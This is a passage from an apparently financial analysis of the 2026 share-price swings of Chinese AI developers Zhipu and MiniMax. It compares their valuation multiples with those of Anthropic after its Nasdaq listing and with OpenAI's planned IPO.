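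MiniMax grew more slowly from a similar base, at least until the summer. Its annualised revenue had passed US$300 million in May. 证券时报 reported in its coverage of the M4 launch that the company's losses also widened during the year. When China Daily asked in late May when MiniMax might make a profit, Yan Junjie replied that the industry's main concern was still to develop faster.

### The plans for Shanghai

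Neither company completed a second listing in 2026. MiniMax signed an agreement on 29 May to begin the supervised preparation that mainland rules require, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*. In June Zhipu set out a plan to raise RMB15 billion on Shanghai's Sci-Tech Innovation Board, but all of its mainland shares were still unlisted at the end of November. MiniMax's market value on 3 December implies about 352 million shares, only slightly more than after the July placing, so it had not made a large share sale in Shanghai either.

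Zhipu's falling share price makes its plan harder to carry out on the original terms. The proposal allows at most 44.6 million new mainland shares, including any over-allotment. To raise RMB15 billion, Zhipu would need to sell them all at about RMB336 (HK$393) each. On the morning of 20 November, its Hong Kong shares traded at HK$323.60. Mainland investors often pay more than Hong Kong ones for technology companies, and might do so for Zhipu. If they don't, Zhipu would have to raise less money or ask shareholders to approve more shares.

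The September deal made a Shanghai listing less urgent because it brought in more than twice the planned RMB15 billion. But more than half of that money is debt, and selling shares in Shanghai would be one way to repay it.

### Kimi K3 and the fall in both shares

Zhipu's shares fell almost 30% on Friday 17 July, the sharpest known one-day fall. The day before, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that one independent ranking put K3 ahead of every other available model, including Anthropic's.

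Moonshot charged US$15 per million output tokens for K3, less than a third of the US$50 for Claude Fable 5 but about 17 times what DeepSeek charged for V4, so K3 did not restart the price war. It threatened Zhipu because Zhipu had justified higher prices by the quality of its models and no longer clearly had the best Chinese one. This fall came four days after the close of the placing, in which investors had bought shares at HK$1,588.

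Chip shares were already falling that week, and K3 seems to have made the sell-off worse. The chipmaker TSMC lost 7% that Friday, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 9%. Zhipu fell much further than either, so K3 was probably the main reason for its fall.

Yet K3 did not visibly take customers from Zhipu, whose annualised revenue rose 60% between early July and the end of August. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Late that month it revealed that it had built Ox-Alpha, an anonymous model that had set a usage record on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Zhipu's shares surged on the news, but the gain did not last.

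| 2026 | Zhipu (HK$) | MiniMax (HK$) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | 1,825 | about 363 |
| 10 July | – | 268.60 |
| 11 September | 793 | – |
| 14 September | 721 | – |
| 6 November | about 426 | – |
| 12 November | about 454 | – |
| 20 November, morning | 323.60 | down over 10% |
| 25 November | – | 87.40 |
| 3 December | – | 132.60 |

(The figure for 6 November is the regulator's price for valuing short positions. The one for 12 November is worked back from the next day's fall.)

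New shares pushed prices down directly, because few people will pay much more for a share than a large investor has just paid. On the Monday after the September announcement, Zhipu closed 9.1% lower at HK$721, just above the HK$714 that the new investors were paying. MiniMax had also closed near its placing price of HK$268 on 10 July, at HK$268.60. There was other bad news for Zhipu in September. Dina (2026), in *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds*, notes that a US advisory had named the company a few days earlier.

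Zhipu's shares fell about 41% between 14 September and 6 November, then fell faster. In the early afternoon of 13 November they were down 9.2% at HK$412.20, according to Eastmoney's *智谱(02513)盘中跌超10% 成交额超32亿港元* (2026). A week later, 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026) reported a price of HK$323.60 soon after the market opened.

MiniMax fell 20.5% in the three trading days to 18 November, although mainland investors bought HK$596 million more of its shares than they sold. It lost another 13.8% on 25 November and closed at HK$87.40, its lowest since listing. That was 47% below the offer price and 93% below the March high.

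证券时报 dates MiniMax's rapid decline from the release of its M3 model on 1 June and attributes it to the end of the lock-up, wider losses, stronger competition and pressure on computing supply. These causes are plausible, but they mostly concern the summer and do not explain why November was so bad.

Wider market conditions caused some of November's fall. Investors expected US interest rates to rise in December after high inflation figures, and higher rates reduce the value of profits that are years away. South Korean shares also fell more than 4% on 20 November. Anthropic had begun trading in New York that week, giving investors who wanted a large AI developer an alternative to the two small Hong Kong stocks. Zhipu's shareholders also knew that the lock-up on 40% of the company would end in early January.

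Zhipu's shares probably fell mainly because they had risen much too far. Its revenue grew quickly while the shares lost most of their value, so investors were paying far less for each dollar of sales. The shares had also become less scarce, because the July expiry and the two placings left almost five times as many free to trade as in the spring. MiniMax's fall is harder to explain, because its shares were already 73% below their March high on 8 July and still lost about three-quarters of their remaining value by 25 November. Investors seem to have doubted that it could keep up with Zhipu and Moonshot.

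### The jump of 4 December and what buyers had gained or lost

Technology shares recovered at the end of November, and both companies rose more than 20% during trading on the 27th. On 3 December MiniMax gained over 19% to HK$132.60, which valued the company at HK$46.7 billion, according to 刘. That evening MiniMax released M4, its largest model so far.

On Friday 4 December MiniMax rose more than 45% at one point, to over HK$192. By midday it was up 27.4% at about HK$169, still slightly above the offer price, and the gain shrank further in the afternoon. 证券时报 reports a two-day gain of just over 30%, which implies a close of roughly HK$145, up about 9% on the day. Zhipu rose more than 19% in the morning but quickly lost the gain and for a time traded below its previous close.

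Investors traded more than HK$14 billion of MiniMax shares that day, over a quarter of the company's value. Many who bought in the first hours were losing money by the close. The speed of the reversal suggests that much of the buying was short-term trading on the news. After a 30% gain in two days, the shares were still well above their November low.

The table uses the estimated close of HK$145 for MiniMax and the 20 November price of HK$323.60 for Zhipu. The Zhipu price probably understates the company's value in early December because the shares later rebounded.

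| Bought at | Zhipu price (HK$) | Gain or loss | MiniMax price (HK$) | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 116.20 | +178% | 165 | −12% |
| First day's close | 131.50 | +146% | 345 | −58% |
| July placing | 1,588 | −80% | 268 | −46% |
| September placing | 714 | −55% | – | – |
| Highest price | 2,980 | −89% | 1,330 | −89% |

MiniMax had done better than Zhipu on the first day of trading. But a retail investor who kept one lot of MiniMax shares from the offering went from a first-day gain of HK$3,600 to a loss of about HK$400 by 4 December. One lot of Zhipu shares had gained more than HK$20,000 even at its November price.

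## The two companies' values against those of OpenAI and Anthropic

At the end of May, Anthropic was worth more than ten times as much as Zhipu, but investors paid 18 times as much for each dollar of Zhipu's sales. By early December, Anthropic had listed in New York and was worth nearly 90 times as much as Zhipu. Investors were also paying about twice as much for each dollar of Anthropic's sales as for each dollar of Zhipu's, at least based on annualised revenue.

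### Values and multiples at three dates

A price-to-sales multiple is a company's value divided by a year's revenue. The multiples below use annualised revenue, which suits companies whose sales change a lot within a year.

| | Value (US$ billion) | Basis of the value | Annualised revenue (US$ billion) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | | | | |
| Zhipu | 7.4 | trading, first-day close | 0.15 | 49 |
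| MiniMax | 13.7 | trading, first-day close | 0.10 | 134 |
| OpenAI | 500 | private share sale, October 2025 | about 20 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 183 | private funding, as of December 2025 | 9 | 20 |
| **End of May** | | | | |
| Zhipu | 91.2 | trading | 0.25 (March) | 365 |
| MiniMax | 33.8 | trading | 0.30 | 113 |
| OpenAI | under 965 | private funding | about 33 (June) | under 29 |
| Anthropic | 965 | private funding round, 28 May | 47 | 21 |
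| **November and December** | | | | |
| Zhipu | 20.2 | trading, 20 November | 1.6 (August) | 13 |
| MiniMax | 7.0 | trading, 4 December | 0.30 (May) | 23 |
| OpenAI | up to 1,000 | its target for a listing | 50 | up to 20 |
| Anthropic | 1,750 | trading, 19 November | 68 (third quarter) | 26 |

The January revenue figures are the roughest. Zhipu's is double its revenue for the second half of 2025, which overstates its annual revenue because on-premise projects finish late in the year. MiniMax's is four times its fourth-quarter revenue. Neither company had published these accounts when it listed. Anthropic's US$183 billion value comes from Fortune (2026), and its US$9 billion revenue comes from an anonymous *Private Company Research Note*. OpenAI's US$20 billion revenue is half of the US$40 billion that Delo.ua's *Творець ChatGPT готується до IPO* reports for August, when revenue was about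 double its level at the end of 2025.

Huxiu reports that the May funding round took Anthropic's value above OpenAI's. OpenAI's revenue for June is calculated backwards from the 50% growth between the second and third quarters given in Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

MiniMax's December value uses a share price of about HK$155. 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026) reports that the shares closed more than 17% higher on 4 December, so they ended above the HK$145 implied by a two-day gain of 30%. Zhipu's value uses the 487.6 million shares in its November return to the Exchange and the 20 November price of HK$323.60. Its shares have risen since, including by over 3% on 3 December (马, 2026, *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*), but they would have to reach about HK$660, twice the November price, for Zhipu's multiple to match Anthropic's.

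Zhipu's multiple fell from 365 to 13 in six months, more because its revenue grew than because its share price fell. Annualised revenue rose 6.4-fold, while the company's value fell by a factor of 4.5. If the shares had stayed at their May value, the multiple would still have dropped to 57. MiniMax's latest annualised revenue figure dates from May, so the fall in its multiple reflects only its lower share price. If its revenue has doubled since then, its multiple is about 12.

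### The growth that a multiple assumes

Investors can reasonably pay a high multiple of revenue if they expect revenue to grow enough. If in five years each company keeps 25% of its revenue as profit and investors pay 25 times profit, it will be worth 6.25 times its revenue. Today's buyers need that value to be 61% higher than what they paid if they want a return of 10% a year. Assuming the company issues no more shares, its revenue must therefore grow by a factor of today's multiple × 1.61 ÷ 6.25.

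| | Multiple | Growth needed in five years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, May | 365 | × 94 | 148% |
| MiniMax, May | 113 | × 29 | 96% |
| Anthropic, May | 21 | × 5.3 | 40% |
| Zhipu, November | 13 | × 3.3 | 27% |
| MiniMax, December | 23 | × 6.0 | 43% |
| Anthropic, November | 26 | × 6.7 | 46% |

On these assumptions, Zhipu would need annual revenue of about US$23 billion by 2031 to justify its May price. Zhipu's own consultants had forecast about US$15 billion for the entire Chinese market in 2030. That forecast may prove much too low, but the May price was justified only if it does and Zhipu also takes most of the market. The November price requires far less revenue, but still depends on Zhipu eventually turning heavy losses into a healthy profit margin.

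### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's wait

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Two days earlier, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to offer 825 million shares at US$70 to US$78 each. Existing shareholders would sell 24 million of these, and Anthropic would sell the rest. The underwriters could buy up to 124 million more.

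Demand allowed Anthropic to go well beyond those terms. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company sold about 980 million shares at a final price of US$83. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the offering raised US$81.3 billion, more than any before it. MiniMax had faced similar demand in January but kept to its maximum price, and its shares more than doubled on the first day. Anthropic raised its price above the range and gave up proportionally much less to the first buyers.

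The offer price valued Anthropic at US$1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). The shares opened at US$111.50 and briefly took the company's value above US$2 trillion, then closed just over US$97, which implies a value of about US$1.75 trillion. A 2 December headline carried by 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念短线走高，MINIMAX涨逾15%，智谱涨逾5%* (2026) reports a record close for the shares, so the company's value in early December was higher than at that earlier close.

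Anthropic's founders kept control, as MiniMax's did, though by a different method. A company they own holds one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the directors.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a US listing in June, but its shares are not yet traded. The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) reported a target valuation of up to US$1 trillion and a possible debut in September. By November, OpenAI planned to list in 2027. Its annualised revenue was about US$50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Landymore adds that OpenAI was struggling to complete a US$20 billion funding round even after reducing the amount it sought. The US$1 trillion valuation is therefore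 only a target from June, and private investors might now pay less.

In January 2026, people could buy shares in Zhipu and MiniMax on an exchange but not in OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI is now the only one of the four without listed shares.

### Size and growth

Anthropic's larger revenue is enough to explain why it is worth more in total than Zhipu. In May it had 188 times Zhipu's annualised revenue but was worth less than 11 times as much. Investors may have paid more per dollar of revenue at Zhipu because a small company can multiply its sales more easily, but size alone does not explain why Zhipu's multiple was below Anthropic's by the autumn, when it still had only about a fortieth of Anthropic's revenue.

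In May, Anthropic was growing faster than Zhipu, although faster growth is the usual reason for a higher multiple. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, while Zhipu's was five times. Anthropic's figures can be derived from its filings, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

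Growth and valuation multiples also had the opposite of the expected relationship later in the year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's quarterly growth at 47%, down from 144% in the previous quarter. Zhipu's annualised revenue rose 60% in about two months that summer, but its shares fell. Investors may have doubted that Zhipu could sustain this growth, but current growth predicts the multiples poorly at both dates.

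### Computing power, models and customers

Anthropic can buy far more computing than Zhipu or MiniMax can. It has committed to spend about US$895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. US$69.8 billion of that is due by the end of September 2027, more than five times what the two Chinese companies raised in 2026. Chinese companies also face export controls on the best chips.

This advantage should raise Anthropic's multiple, because a developer needs chips to turn demand into revenue. That is consistent with the November figures but makes the May figures harder to justify. The commitments are also a risk, because they equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a data company, estimated that Anthropic's value could fall from US$1.42 trillion to US$1.27 trillion if it spent over US$600 billion on computing before 2031 and revenue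 did not keep up. Anthropic has so far committed US$447.5 billion for that period.

Anthropic also has better models and can charge more for them. MiniMax sells M4 abroad at US$3.10 per million output tokens, 证券时报 reports, while Anthropic charged US$50 for Claude Fable 5. MiniMax must sell about 16 output tokens to take in what Anthropic earns from one. This helps explain the gap in revenue, but not why investors would pay more for a dollar of MiniMax's revenue, unless they expected the Chinese models to catch up. Some investors probably expected that of Zhipu in May. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Zhipu's models in July, Zhipu's shares fell almost 30% in a day.

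The gap in customers is just as wide. In the year to the end of September, about 250 customers each spent at least US$10 million with Anthropic. Together they spent at least US$2.5 billion, more than Zhipu's annualised revenue. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in Zhipu and MiniMax's home market, but the two companies share that market with ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Zhipu's access to foreign customers improved in October, when Amazon's cloud service began selling GLM-5.3 and paying Zhipu according to use. Headlines in 第一财经's *智谱跌超3%* (2026) report this and also that Zhipu's own platform had 10 million developers in November. The August revenue works out to only US$160 a year per developer, so most of them presumably pay nothing.

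### Scarce shares and political risk

Scarcity explains the Chinese companies' high multiples in May better than their businesses do. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed yet, and only 4% of Zhipu's shares, worth about US$3.5 billion, were free to trade. Xiong Wei, a UBS analyst cited by Lee, also attributed part of the price to scarcity.

The percentage of shares on the market cannot be the whole reason, however. Anthropic sold only about 5.4% of its shares, almost the same percentage as MiniMax's free float in the spring, and its multiple was 26. But Anthropic's 5.4% was worth over US$80 billion, and the company set aside up to a fifth of the offering for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Investors could therefore put in far more money before they had to bid against one another.

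The timing also limits how much of the Chinese decline Anthropic's listing can explain. Zhipu had already fallen from HK$2,410 in June to HK$793 by 11 September, more than two months before Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq. The July lock-up expiry and Zhipu's sales of new shares are more direct causes of that fall, although investors had known since June that both US companies planned to list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the week of Anthropic's debut that demand for AI shares still far exceeded supply, though he had an interest in saying so before his own company's offering. If he was right, some of that demand was no longer going to Hong Kong.

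Zhipu was on the Entity List throughout, so political risk should have lowered its valuation from the start. Its multiple rose from 49 to 365 and then fell to 13 under the same restriction, so the restriction cannot explain the swings. If Dina was right about the suspension of Claude Fable 5, politics helped Zhipu's shares in June. Anthropic also faces political pressure. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned its chief executive in an October letter that its offering could make the financial system riskier. A discount for Chinese politics may partly explain Zhipu's low multiple now, but it would be hard to separate from doubts about competition and cash.

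### How far the figures can be compared

The companies do not all calculate annualised revenue the same way. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of sales to pay-by-use customers by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income (Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI combines active subscriptions with a projection of the coming year's use, so its figure depends more on its own forecasts.

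Anthropic's reported revenue run rate has closely matched its accounts. The company reported US$47 billion in May, and its second-quarter revenue times four was US$46 billion. In August the run rate was above US$65 billion, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO*, and third-quarter revenue times four was US$68 billion. Zhipu has not yet published accounts that could be used to check its August figure of US$1.6 billion.

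Reported revenue gives a rather different comparison:

| Value divided by | Zhipu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May: annualised revenue | 365 | 21 |
| May: revenue for 2025 | 885 | 210 |
| November: annualised revenue | 13 | 26 |
| November: revenue from July 2025 to June 2026 | 93 | 89 |

Zhipu was still more expensive than Anthropic relative to revenue in May, but by a factor of four instead of 18, because Anthropic's revenue had risen so much since 2025. In November, the two companies' multiples of reported revenue were almost the same. The claim that Zhipu had become cheaper than Anthropic therefore depends on the sales growth Zhipu announced for July and August.

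Sales through cloud companies add another difficulty. If a customer pays Amazon US$100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps US$30, Anthropic could record either US$100 of revenue and US$30 of costs (gross) or US$70 of revenue (net). In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected regulators and investors to examine this choice closely. According to the anonymous research note, Anthropic uses the gross method, and its net revenue might be 25% to 30% lower. That estimate is weakly sourced and predates the company's filing, but it would raise Anthropic's November multiple from 26 to between 34 and 37.

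OpenAI's revenue needs a similar adjustment, since Microsoft receives a fifth of it, according to *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026). Subtracting that fifth would raise OpenAI's revenue multiple at a US$1 trillion value from 20 to 25. Anthropic's figures are also somewhat circular, because Amazon and Google are its largest investors and also its largest sources of revenue (PitchBook, 2026).

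A dollar of sales is also worth more to a company that keeps more of it as profit. Excluding share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic made an operating profit of 15% of revenue in the third quarter. Zhipu's adjusted loss in the first half was about twice its revenue. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was US$13.5 billion, more than it takes in over three months at its annualised rate. In 2025 it spent US$34 billion and took in US$13 billion, as Stan reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Anthropic's margin is so much better than Zhipu's that a multiple of 26 for Anthropic and 13 for Zhipu could easily be consistent.

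Net losses are a misleading basis for comparison. Anthropic lost US$104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but its operating loss was only US$1.26 billion. Most of the rest came from convertible notes, which it had to record at a higher value as its valuation rose. MiniMax's preferred shares had caused the same kind of loss before its listing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised US$141 billion and still had US$131 billion on hand.

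Private and public values also rest on different evidence. In May, investors who could examine Anthropic's business put in US$65 billion at one negotiated price, while trading in a very small free float set Zhipu's value. The private round was probably a more reliable measure of what large investors would pay, although a daily price is usually the better guide because it reflects new information quickly.

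### Who was right about the Chinese shares

Lee argued in June that the companies' financial results had never fully supported their prices. He calculated that Zhipu had briefly traded at over 1,000 times its 2025 revenue. The shares then more than doubled within days, so anyone who bet against them because of his argument could have lost heavily. By late November, Zhipu had fallen about 70% from HK$1,097, its price when he wrote, and MiniMax was about 60% lower in early December.

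His prediction about what would replace scarcity has been less accurate. He expected investors to start rewarding companies that turned technology into revenue, but Zhipu's shares fell even though the company did this faster than almost anyone had forecast. Dina's question from the same month, whether such an unprofitable laboratory could build a lasting business, is still open. Zhipu has since used its high share price to raise a great deal of money, but it has spent much of it.

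JPMorgan was Zhipu's most prominent defender. In June it forecast that Zhipu's 2026 revenue would be about RMB4.4 billion, which looks likely to prove right. Zhipu needed about US$500 million in the second half of the year to reach that figure, and at August's rate it would earn that much in four months. But investors who bought Zhipu's shares in late June because of JPMorgan's view of the business have lost most of their money. The bank also downgraded MiniMax in June, and it was right to prefer Zhipu.

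The older, lower price targets have been the most accurate. Zhipu was trading at HK$323.60 on 20 November, between Douglas Kim's January valuation of HK$223 and JPMorgan's early forecast of HK$400 for the end of 2026.
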